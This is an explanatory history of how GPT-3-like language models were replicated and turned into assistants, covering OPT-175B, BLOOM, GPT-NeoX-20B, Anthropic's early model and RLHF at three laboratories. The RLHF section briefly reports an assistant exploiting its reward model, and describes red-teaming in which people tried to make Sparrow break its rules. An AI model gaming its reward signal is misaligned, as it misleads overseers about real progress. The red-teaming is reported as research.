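Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 chips between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022. It used Megatron to split each layer among chips, and its own software to spread the parameters and optimizer state across the cluster so that no chip had to hold a full copy. The team therefore did not need pipeline parallelism.

Meta also published the engineers' logbook of the run. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on the fast.ai forum, describes it as 114 pages on months of round-the-clock work by nine people. Much of that work was dealing with broken hardware. The engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, each time running tests to find the faulty servers before resuming from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 servers and estimate that the software recovered from about 70 other failures on its own.

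Meta's total for the computation was 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The usual formula gives 3.15 × 10^23, and the difference is probably due to recalculated results, as with Gopher. Dividing Meta's total by the cluster's best speed, 147 trillion operations a second per chip, gives the shortest possible training time:

(4.3 × 10^23) / (992 × 147 × 10^12) ≈ 2.95 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 34 days

The run took 62 days, so the cluster did only about 55% of the work it could have done in that time. Stoppages, steps repeated after restarts, and periods when the chips ran more slowly accounted for the rest.

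The other recurring problem was divergence, in which the loss suddenly rises and the model gets worse. Zhang and colleagues usually went back to an earlier copy of the model and continued training with a lower learning rate. To choose the copy, they watched a factor called the loss scale. The chips stored the model's parameters in a compact format that rounds very small numbers to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by this factor before calculating corrections to the parameters, then divided it out. The software reduced the factor whenever a number became too large for the format. Before a divergence, the factor tended to collapse towards zero while the last layer's outputs grew sharply. The team therefore restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and the outputs would shrink again.

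The engineers tried other remedies during the run. Early on, they cut the maximum size of each correction from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall, and switched back. A newer version of Megatron made training faster and steadier. Meta could not afford to repeat the run with each change left out in turn, so nobody knows which changes were necessary. Trials on small models are a poor substitute. The abstract of a talk about OPT at the engineering conference @Scale lists the limits of small-scale experiments among its topics.

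Engineers have since automated much of this. Meta's later Llama 3 model, which ran on 16,000 chips, had 419 failures in 54 days, and software handled 99% of the recoveries, according to slides on sam.onl (2026). That is about one failure per 2,000 chip-days, compared with one per 600 for OPT.

### How close the copy came

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks, with OpenAI's prompts where they could. Without examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten. On three more, both models gave erratic results, probably because the tests had so few questions. OPT did better on one task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and worse on a set of hard science questions and a reading test called MultiRC. (The paper puts the number of weaker tasks at three but names only these two, and the total comes to 16 only with two.)

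Part of the gap came from how the models were tested. When the team tested GPT-3 on MultiRC through OpenAI's paid service, it could not reproduce OpenAI's published score. For few-shot prompting, the paper's text describes the two models' average results as similar, but the caption of the accompanying chart says that OPT lags behind.

Cottier estimates that OPT was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across the 14 tasks he could compare. He counts it as a successful replication because his definition allows a difference of up to 2%. But Rethink Priorities acknowledges in a note that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that he chose it partly because Meta had called the two models comparable, so his verdict on OPT depends to some extent on Meta's own assessment.

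The models differed more in how they handled offensive text. OPT was better at recognising hate speech, scoring 0.81 out of 1 against GPT-3's 0.67 when the test used its most detailed prompts. It was also more likely to produce toxic text, and it preferred stereotyped sentences slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unmoderated Reddit conversations in OPT's training data explain both the strength and the weaknesses. They add that OpenAI's service may have included safety measures that the original GPT-3 lacked, so the comparison may not be quite between the two models as trained.

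### What the copy cost

Cottier estimated what each developer spent. The ranges are his 90% intervals:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

By the central estimates, OPT's final run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, but the interval for GPT-3 is so wide that the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to about twenty. The total project costs are even less certain, because Cottier assumed that a whole project takes two to five times as much compute as its final run. Zhang and colleagues estimated that OPT's total carbon emissions, including trials and downtime, were about twice those of the final run. If the total cost was also twice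 that of the final run, Meta spent about $3.4 million.

Cottier thinks better chips account for most of the saving. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, compared with 125 trillion for the V100 that OpenAI used, and in 2022 the two cost about the same to rent. The A100 also has more than twice as much memory, so the model fits on fewer chips.

Meta also used its chips better. OpenAI's ran at about 20% of their maximum speed, or 25 trillion operations a second each, while OPT's reached 47%:

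147 / 25 ≈ 5.9

The chips' higher maximum speed contributes a factor of 2.5, and better use of the chips contributes a factor of about 2.4. The second factor is somewhat too high if Meta's speed includes recalculated results. Meta AI credits the combination of its own software and Megatron, which it says ran 17% faster than Nvidia's researchers had managed on similar hardware.

OpenAI's published settings saved less. Cottier estimates that having a complete list of settings reduces the total compute needed to replicate a model like GPT-3 by 8%, with an interval of 1% to 20%. The GPT-3 paper probably saved rivals more by showing that the design worked, but that saving is harder to quantify.

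Meta finished training two months before DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, so it also copied GPT-3's poor balance of parameters and training text. Cottier calculated that a developer who knew DeepMind's rule for balancing the two could match GPT-3 with a third of the compute, using a model of 15 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants in that rule, which raises the compute needed to about 60% of GPT-3's.

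### Why it took almost two years

Meta announced OPT 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier attributes the slow spread of such models mainly to the cost of compute and the shortage of engineers who had trained models with billions of parameters. Most organisations faced these obstacles, but they hardly explain Meta's delay. A few million dollars for compute is a small sum for Meta, and it had some of the engineers, having already trained dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion. Cottier estimates that the lack of open training code delayed the project by only about two weeks.

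Cottier estimates that OPT took 78 days to produce, which would place the start in October 2021. More than 16 of the 23 months had passed by then, and another four passed between the end of training and the announcement. Most of the delay therefore came before Meta started the work.

One likely reason for waiting is that researchers gain little from a replication. Cottier points out that a team with the resources to copy GPT-3 can usually get more attention, and a more useful product, by building something bigger or different. DeepMind, Naver and AI21 all did so, but they kept their weights private, as OpenAI had, so there was still reason to make an open copy. Meta may also have waited because its researchers, like Google's, had been putting their effort into a different approach, large sparse models.

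### GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM

Cottier found only one other project that set out to replicate GPT-3, the volunteer group EleutherAI, which was founded for that purpose. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, told him of two further attempts, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Russian bank Sber and a Japanese model half that size, but neither came near GPT-3's performance. BigScience's BLOOM was closer to GPT-3 in scale, but its makers wanted a multilingual model rather than a replica.

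| | OPT-175B | GPT-NeoX-20B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | EleutherAI | BigScience |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 20 billion | 176 billion |
| Training finished | 6 January 2022 | 25 January 2022 | July 2022 |
| Source of the compute | Meta | CoreWeave, a cloud company | French research agencies |
| Access to the weights | On request | Anyone | Anyone |
| Performance against GPT-3, in Cottier's view | Similar | Worse | Similar |

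EleutherAI paid nothing for its chips. At first it used a Google programme that lends TPUs to researchers, but this did not provide enough of them for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave then offered Nvidia chips, because it was setting up its business and wanted to test its machines and learn what customers with large models would need. The resulting run took about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 30% of GPT-3's compute and just below Cottier's minimum for a GPT-3-like model.

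The volunteers had taught themselves most of what they needed. They had trained several models with one to four billion parameters and one with six billion before they started on GPT-NeoX-20B. They took their settings from the GPT-3 paper, which Cottier thinks saved them a month. But he estimates that they lost about two months because no suitable training code was public, and another four weeks because no dataset was large enough. Stella Biderman, one of the two main contributors, told him that they had also talked at length with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and "probably got a bit lucky" in succeeding after so little testing.

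Sid Black said the group lacked chips more than skill. CoreWeave's budget was limited and chips were scarce. Black estimated a 40% to 50% chance that the team could have trained a full-size model with enough compute. Cottier suspected this was too high, because the larger run would have brought unforeseen problems, but he still put the chance above 20%. Another participant has said that the group stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. If so, its failure to reach GPT-3's size is weaker evidence that compute was the barrier.

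BigScience, a research workshop, relied on public money for the computing power to train BLOOM. Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, organised the workshop with two French computing bodies, GENCI and IDRIS. GENCI and France's national research centre, the CNRS, contributed about €3 million worth of time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Training used 384 of its A100 chips for three and a half months, according to sam.onl. That is about two thirds of the chip time that OPT took.

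The workshop was open to anyone, and hundreds of academics and independent researchers joined. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, whom Black considered the main force behind BLOOM, told Cottier that a few dozen people worked on the model's design but probably only three on running the training. The engineers faced the same instability as Meta. In one trial run, the model needed about 2,000 steps to recover from a single jump in the loss. They added a normalisation step directly after the table that turns tokens into numbers. Because this step has its own parameters, they had to include it from the start and could not add it to a run already in trouble.

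Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, no university, volunteer group or state laboratory had publicly produced a GPT-3-like model without the help of a well-funded AI company. BLOOM fits that pattern because Hugging Face was involved. Even so, a handful of engineers with borrowed machines could reach GPT-3's scale by mid-2022, which suggests that a team that could get the chips could by then acquire the expertise fairly easily.

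### What a replication can prove

OPT shows that once GPT-3's results were known, other teams could reproduce them without a secret insight from OpenAI. Meta worked from a published design, mostly public text and open software, and came within a few points of GPT-3 on most tests. Any experienced team would try the remedies recorded in Meta's logbook. If OpenAI had some unpublished trick, it accounted for no more than that small gap in performance.

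Personal contacts weaken this conclusion slightly. Susan Zhang, the first-named author of the OPT paper, had earlier worked at OpenAI on a system that played the video game Dota 2. Zhang did not co-write the GPT-3 paper, so Zhang's experience there was probably in running large training jobs, not in GPT-3's particular methods. EleutherAI also had conversations with OpenAI researchers. By late 2021 Meta could use faster chips, the improved Megatron and the papers of several other developers, so its success does not show that a team could have copied GPT-3 as easily in the summer of 2020.

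A replication of GPT-3 cannot show that anyone would have tried to build such a model without it. Meta took its model's size, the length of its training and its measure of success from OpenAI's paper, and without GPT-3 EleutherAI would have had nothing to replicate. Both groups also had an existence proof in Wiener's sense. OPT's engineers knew that a model of the same shape had trained successfully, so when their loss diverged again they could assume that the fault lay in their settings or machines, whereas OpenAI's engineers could not have been sure of that in their own run.

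## Anthropic's early assistants and their counterparts at other laboratories

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with a group of former OpenAI researchers, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. By the end of that year, the company had trained a language model that meets Cottier's definition of GPT-3-like. Anthropic had a more direct link to GPT-3 than any other developer, because some of the same people built both models.

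Askell, Bai and colleagues described the new model that December in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Eight of the paper's 22 authors had also co-written the GPT-3 paper, including Tom Brown and Ben Mann, its first two authors, and Dario Amodei, its last. Sam McCandlish led the training, often with Jared Kaplan, and the two are named first on OpenAI's scaling-law paper. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several of its founders developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the work on GPT-3.

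### A base model from the makers of GPT-3

The model has 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic trained it on 400 billion tokens:

6 × (52 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^23

Anthropic's model used about 40% of GPT-3's training compute. Askell and colleagues write that they trained it in much the same way as GPT-3, but Python code made up a tenth of the training text, and the model could take in 8,192 tokens at once, four times as many as GPT-3. Staff who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic brought the knowledge behind the model with them, so it cannot count as an independent discovery, even if nobody took any code.

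The amount of text is harder to explain by inheritance. Anthropic used 7.7 tokens per parameter, which was over four times GPT-3's ratio and much closer than GPT-3's to DeepMind's later figure of 20. By the rule that Kaplan and McCandlish had published in 2020, the best model for this much compute would have had roughly 150 to 250 billion parameters. The higher ratio is weak evidence that Anthropic had found DeepMind's correction for itself, because it did not fit the amount of text to each model's size. It trained all seven of its models, from 13 million parameters upwards, on the same 400 billion tokens. Anthropic also needed a model that people could chat with thousands of times, which favoured a smaller one.

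### Making an assistant with a prompt

Several laboratories next turned text predictors into assistants, and this step is a better candidate for a multiple discovery. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, continues whatever text it receives, and the most likely continuation of a question is often not an answer. When Rae and colleagues typed "What am I thinking?" into Gopher three times, it produced a diary entry about waking at night, a note about films to watch, and a string of further questions.

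Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", meaning that it should do what the user asks, give accurate information, admit what it does not know, and refuse to help with dangerous acts. Their simplest method was a long prompt. Kaplan and a colleague, Catherine Olsson, wrote 14 fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The model receives these before the user's message and continues in the same manner. This is the few-shot prompting used with GPT-3, except that the examples demonstrate a character instead of a task. The prompt also improved the larger models' scores on tests of harmlessness, even though none of its conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

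The prompt filled about four fifths of the space the model had for text, and it would not have fitted into GPT-3 or Gopher at all. Anthropic therefore developed context distillation, which trains a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original does with it. The copy learns by reducing this loss:

loss = D_KL( p_0(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p_0(X | C) is the original model's predictions with the prompt, and p_θ(X) is the copy's predictions without it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of predictions differ and is zero when they agree.

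Context distillation is meant to make a model behave as if the prompt were already in its context, which fine-tuning on the prompt does not do. For example, if the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes the model more likely to produce such lists, but not to begin with 64. Context distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt itself, with contractors preferring the prompted model about 53% of the time.

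Askell and colleagues also trained preference models, which score a reply by how much people would like it. These did much better than models trained to imitate good examples when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but offered little advantage when an answer was either right or wrong, as with code that must pass a test. The team first trained the preference models on about eight million pairs of texts from public websites, using signals such as votes on Stack Exchange answers, so that they would need less human feedback.

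DeepMind took nearly the same first step and published it the same month. The prompt for its dialogue version of Gopher, only about 800 tokens long, describes a respectful, polite and truthful assistant and then gives a sample conversation. Unlike Anthropic's prompt, it shows the assistant declining some questions, such as which president was better. Rae and colleagues also fine-tuned Gopher on five billion tokens of dialogue from the web. In 1,400 ratings, people liked the fine-tuned and prompted versions equally.

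Without a prompt, Anthropic's larger models wrote more toxic text than its smaller ones, and the larger models in Gopher's family did the same when the input was toxic. The prompts removed this trend in both families. The two groups used different models and toxicity detectors, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the effect is real.

Neither group seems to have relied on the other. Askell and colleagues do not mention Gopher, which DeepMind was keeping private while they worked. The current version of the Gopher paper cites Anthropic's as recent work with a similar result, but it also cites a paper from 2022, so DeepMind may have added the remark later. DeepMind must have written its prompt in 2021, because the assistant in it says that Joe Biden took office "earlier this year". The two groups' prompts also have little in common.

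This is therefore a multiple discovery, though a small one. Both groups had started from the GPT-3 paper, and some of their members already knew each other. In 2019, when both were at OpenAI, Amanda Askell and Geoffrey Irving, who later worked on Gopher's dialogue version, wrote an article on AI safety together.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model's parameters to suit people's judgements. It starts with a model that already behaves roughly like an assistant, either because of a prompt or because the developer has fine-tuned it on good replies. People then read two or more of its replies to the same message and choose the best.

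The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, also called a reward model. It gives each reply a score, r, and the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula gives a 73% chance that people will prefer A. With a lead of two points, the chance is 88%.

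Next, the assistant writes many new replies and the reward model scores them, so nobody has to read them all. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Left unchecked, this would favour replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

total reward = r − λ × D_KL(assistant ‖ starting model)

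The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer can then collect new choices between the improved assistant's replies and repeat the process.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how an assistant can exploit a reward model. They trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and used only one to train the assistant. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two models' scores showed fairly similar improvement. Beyond that, the reward model used in training scored the assistant higher than the other did, so some of the apparent progress was not real.

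### Four assistants compared

In 2022, three laboratories published papers on assistants trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT in March. Bai and colleagues presented Anthropic's assistant in April. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Sparrow in September. Google had used a different method for LaMDA.

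| | LaMDA | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 137 billion parameters | 175 billion | 52 billion | 70 billion |
| Training before RLHF | No RLHF | Fine-tuning on replies that people wrote | Context distillation | Fine-tuning on replies that people rated well |
| Human judgements | Ratings of single replies | Rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts | About 162,000 choices between two replies | Choices among replies, and reports of broken rules |
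| Can look things up | Yes | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI had a data advantage because it was already selling access to GPT-3. Most of its prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT, which it had trained only on written examples. OpenAI hired 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' replies to other prompts. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. In tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

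Anthropic collected about 118,000 choices between replies for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. For the harm set, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the worse of two replies. Over about five weeks, the team retrained the assistant roughly once a week and gave the crowdworkers each new version. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by how well they wrote, and later found that the company's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues advise treating this result with caution.

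Feedback on helpfulness conflicted with feedback on harmlessness. A preference model trained mainly on one did worse than chance at judging the other. Training on a mixture worked much better, especially for large models. According to Bai and colleagues, this conflict was the main thing missing from the work on InstructGPT, which was not trained for harmlessness.

OpenAI and Anthropic also reached different conclusions about how RLHF affects performance on standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues found that it made GPT-3 worse at several of them, including HellaSwag, and they reduced the losses by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training. Bai and colleagues saw such losses only in small models. Their two largest models improved on nearly every test, including HellaSwag, when the prompt contained no examples. The two projects differed in so many ways that the reason for the different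 results is unclear.

DeepMind built Sparrow on Chinchilla and gave it 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Participants received one rule at a time and tried to make Sparrow break it. One kind of reward model predicted which reply people would prefer, and another predicted whether a reply broke a rule. Sparrow could also search Google and show the passage it had used. When it did this for factual questions, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the passage 78% of the time. Participants got Sparrow to break the chosen rule in 8% of conversations, far less often than Chinchilla with only a prompt. The training did not help with every rule. Sparrow still gave medical and legal advice, partly because it found convincing web pages to support it.

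None of these results shows which assistant was best, because each laboratory compared its model mainly with its own earlier versions, on its own questions.

LaMDA is the least closely related of the four. Google's raters judged each reply separately, as they had for Meena, instead of choosing between replies. The developers then fine-tuned the model on rated conversations and trained it to rank its own candidate replies, without reinforcement learning. Google thus had its own way of turning a base model into an assistant, even though GPT-3 had influenced the base model. LaMDA in turn influenced later work, since Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that Sparrow's rules resemble LaMDA's safety objectives.

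### The first Claude

Anthropic writes in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began offering Claude to others once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. NDTV dates the launch to March 2023, about a year after that training and four months after ChatGPT's launch.

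Dario Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast interview that Anthropic had held Claude back because it feared a release would "kick off an arms race", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said this caution proved "very commercially expensive".

Both accounts come from the company and date from after ChatGPT's success, when the company had a reason to say it had built an assistant first. The date is still credible, because the paper by Bai and colleagues describes a working assistant in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, though it is unclear whether that assistant was the first Claude. The motive for holding Claude back is harder to check. The 2023 statement mentions the need to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous systems, which fits Amodei's later explanation, but it gives research as the reason for the delay.

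### One research tradition in several buildings

The three RLHF assistants build on a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers used people's choices between short video clips to teach simulated robots to move and a program to play Atari games. Christiano's five co-authors included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later helped found Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and co-led the InstructGPT team.

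OpenAI researchers first applied the method to language models in the September 2019 paper that Irving co-wrote. Ouyang and colleagues name it as one of two papers whose method they followed. By 2022, of its eight authors, Irving was the last-named author on Sparrow, Christiano and Jeff Wu had worked on InstructGPT, and Amodei and Brown were at Anthropic. Each of the three assistants therefore had at least one maker who had co-written the 2019 paper.

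They also stayed in touch. Askell worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI, and is an author of both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's first paper. Leike and Wu commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper, which also thanks Christiano for helpful discussions. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues call Anthropic's paper "concurrent work" and adopt its three criteria of helpful, honest and harmless. Glaese and colleagues adopt them too, but replace "honest" with "correct".

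The best argument for independence is the timing. Anthropic was already collecting people's choices between replies in December 2021, three months before the InstructGPT paper, so it did not start in response to that paper. But its founders had helped to invent the method, so they did not need the paper to learn about it. Askell and colleagues explain that the work had not begun earlier because researchers lacked a general-purpose model capable enough to practise on. Once such models existed, several groups that already knew the method could apply it at about the same time.

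RLHF assistants were therefore one research tradition continued at three companies, not a multiple discovery. Each laboratory added something different, such as Sparrow's separate rules and Anthropic's weekly retraining. Anthropic moved further from the shared method in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), keeping human feedback for helpfulness but using feedback from an AI model to train for harmlessness.

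## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the developers of the 16 later models in this table independently discovered what OpenAI had found with GPT-3, although several worked out parts of the design themselves. The models are listed in the order they finished training. A tilde marks an estimate, and a question mark means the value is unknown or unpublished. Many of the completion dates come from Cottier, who warns that his database of these models is incomplete and does not always use the most reliable sources. Compute is 6 × N × D, except for Yuan 1.0 and LaMDA, where it is the developer's own total, and GPT-NeoX-20B and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, where published estimates conflict.

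| Model and laboratory | Finished | Published | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Chips | Software | Staff links to OpenAI | Stated relation to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | ~Oct 2019 | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.1 | V100, number ? | Own | – | – |
| Gopher, DeepMind | Dec 2020 | Dec 2021 | 280 | 300 | 5.0 | 4,096 TPUv3 | JAX, Haiku | Irving | GPT-3 gave an "organizational push" |
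| PanGu-α, Huawei and partners | ~early 2021 | Apr 2021 | 207 | ~40 | ~0.5 | 2,048 Ascend 910 | MindSpore | None known | Inspired by it |
| HyperCLOVA, Naver | ~May 2021 | May 2021 | 82 | 300 | 1.5 | 1,024 A100 | Megatron-LM | None known | Korean variant |
| Wu Dao 2.0, BAAI | By June 2021 | June 2021 | 1,750 (sparse) | ? | ? | ? | FastMoE | None known | Ten times larger |
| Jurassic-1, AI21 | ~June 2021 | Aug 2021 | 178 | 300 | 3.2 | Over 800, type ? | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | None known | Inspired by it |
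| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | ~July 2021 | Oct 2021 | 530 | 270 | 8.6 | A100, at least 2,240 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | Child, from an unknown date | Cites its few-shot results |
| Yuan 1.0, Inspur | ~July 2021 | Oct 2021 | 245 | ~180–240 | 3.5 | 2,128, type ? | ? | None known | Compares compute |
| LaMDA, Google | By Sept 2021 | Jan 2022 | 137 | ~430 | 3.6 | 1,024 TPUv3 | Successor to GShard | Luan (advice) | Inspired by it and Meena |
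| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu | ~Sept 2021 | Dec 2021 | 260 | ~27 or ~200 | ~0.4 or ~3.1 | ~2,048 Nvidia | Baidu's own | None known | ? |
| PaLM, Google | ~Nov 2021 | Apr 2022 | 540 | 780 | 25 | Thousands of TPUv4 | JAX, Pathways | Luan | Credits it with few-shot learning |
| 52-billion model, Anthropic | By Dec 2021 | Dec 2021 | 52 | 400 | 1.2 | ? | ? | Eight GPT-3 authors | Much the same training |
| OPT-175B, Meta | Jan 2022 | May 2022 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 | 992 A100 | Megatron-LM, own | Zhang, from another project | Replication |
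| GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | Jan 2022 | Feb 2022 | 20 | ~470 | ~0.5–0.9 | 96 A100 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | Conversations | Attempted replication |
| Chinchilla, DeepMind | By Mar 2022 | Mar 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9 | TPUs, number ? | JAX, Haiku | None known | Corrects its proportions |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua and Zhipu | July 2022 | Aug 2022 | 130 | 400 | 3.1 | 768 A100 | ? | None known | "Pioneer for this effort" |
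| BLOOM, BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | 176 | ~366 | ~3.9 | 384 A100 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | None known | Multilingual, not a replica |

The row for HyperCLOVA describes its 82-billion-parameter version, because estimates for the 204-billion one range from 5.4 × 10^22 to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

For PanGu-α, the developers' own settings imply ten times as much compute as the table gives. *Yuan 1.0* puts it at 796 petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is much closer to the table's figure. If Inspur counted recalculated results, which add about a third, that would roughly account for the remaining gap. PanGu-α's training therefore probably did stop early, although Inspur may have relied on the same published chart as Ding and Xiao. If Inspur counted its own model in the same way, Yuan 1.0 took about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, slightly less than GPT-3.

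### What changes when completion dates replace publication dates

Gopher's position changes most when the models are ordered by completion date instead of release date. Six of the other models came out between GPT-3 and the month DeepMind announced Gopher, but only GPT-3 was clearly finished before Gopher. Cottier guessed that PanGu-α was finished in about October 2020, which would put it ahead of Gopher, but its training data includes web pages from December 2020.

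LaMDA also moves earlier in the order. Google published its details in January 2022, but a Google paper of 3 September 2021 had already used the base model in experiments on following instructions. The order in mid-2021 remains uncertain because some of Cottier's 90% intervals for completion dates are eight months wide. HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG and Yuan 1.0 could have been completed in almost any order.

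Publication dates are least reliable for the companies with the most resources. DeepMind waited a year to publish and Google waited about five months with PaLM, while the delay was no more than about a month for GPT-NeoX-20B, GLM-130B and BLOOM. Even after correcting for these delays, no successor dates from before May 2020.

### How each model relates to GPT-3

| Model | Classification | Deciding evidence |
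|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Follow-up work within an older programme, perhaps with inherited knowledge | Scaling began before the GPT-3 paper, but a smaller version reuses its settings |
| PanGu-α | Follow-up work | Its makers wanted a Chinese counterpart |
| HyperCLOVA | Follow-up work | Most versions have GPT-3's layer counts |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Follow-up work, mainly to Google's sparse models | FastMoE reimplements Google's design |
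| Jurassic-1 | Follow-up work with an original network shape | Learning rates and batch sizes from the GPT-3 paper |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Follow-up work within an older engineering programme | Learning rate extrapolated from GPT-3's |
| Yuan 1.0 | Probably follow-up work | The next version's paper calls the design similar to GPT-3's |
| LaMDA | Follow-up work to both Meena and GPT-3 | Google dropped Meena's two-part design |
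| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Probably follow-up work | Baidu's previous model had only 10 billion parameters |
| PaLM | Follow-up work | Google called the design a "well-established recipe" |
| Anthropic's model | Inherited knowledge | The same people had built GPT-3 |
| OPT-175B | Replication | Declared aim, with the same layers and width |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Replication that fell short | Declared aim, but a ninth of the size |
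| Chinchilla | Follow-up work to Gopher, with an original correction | DeepMind's own 400 training runs |
| GLM-130B | Follow-up work with a different training task | Width taken from GPT-3 |
| BLOOM | Follow-up work | GPT-3's size, but a multilingual aim |

Cottier reached a similar result using a different method. He identified nine GPT-3-like models that came before OPT and classed all of them as follow-up work. The evidence is weakest for Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, whose developers said little about why they started.

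The number of cases also depends on the compute threshold. In his database, Cottier describes a GPT-3-like model as one trained with compute comparable to GPT-3's or greater, which is stricter than the minimum of 10^23 FLOP he uses elsewhere. Read strictly, that description would exclude Anthropic's model and the 82-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA.

### Why the models resemble one another

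Some of the resemblance is copying. Four of the later models trained on exactly 300 billion tokens, and three are within 2% of GPT-3's size. The chips did not require these numbers. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) describes Baichuan 2, a later Chinese series whose larger model has 13 billion parameters and trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training that model took about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, two thirds of GPT-3's compute, though it is a thirteenth of the size.

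Hardware limits explain more of the shared engineering. Rae and colleagues trained Gopher with five techniques, and Zeng and colleagues list the same five for PanGu-α: data parallelism, tensor parallelism, pipeline parallelism, splitting the optimizer state across chips, and recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The two teams worked separately, with different chips and software, and DeepMind was still keeping Gopher secret when PanGu-α came out. But both had to fit a model with over 200 billion parameters onto chips that could each hold only a small part of it, and both could draw on earlier papers that described all five techniques.

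The chips also affected how developers combined these techniques. Connections within a pod of 1,024 Google TPUs were so fast that DeepMind did not need pipeline parallelism until a run outgrew the pod. Gopher ran on four times as many chips, so DeepMind used pipelining between pods. Pipelining took up 9% of the chips' time with batches of six million tokens and about twice that with batches of three million, so using a large batch was partly a way to keep the chips busy.

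There is less evidence that laboratories arrived at the same design through their own experiments. Inspur's tests gave it some reason to prefer next-token prediction. But GLM-130B later roughly matched GPT-3 using a different training task, so next-token prediction was not the only option that worked.

A better example is the limit on the size of each correction to the parameters, which helps keep training stable. OpenAI set it at 1.0 for GPT-3. DeepMind lowered it to 0.25 for its two largest models in 2020 and published the figure in December 2021. Meta's engineers began their run in November 2021 and cut their limit from 1.0 to 0.3 early on. They probably had not seen DeepMind's figure, so this may be a small multiple discovery made while following up or copying GPT-3.

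### Which differences matter

A difference is substantial if it changes what the model can do or what its makers had to learn. Gopher's simpler normalisation and Jurassic-1's wider layers are small differences by this standard, because another team could have copied either from a published paper without changing much else.

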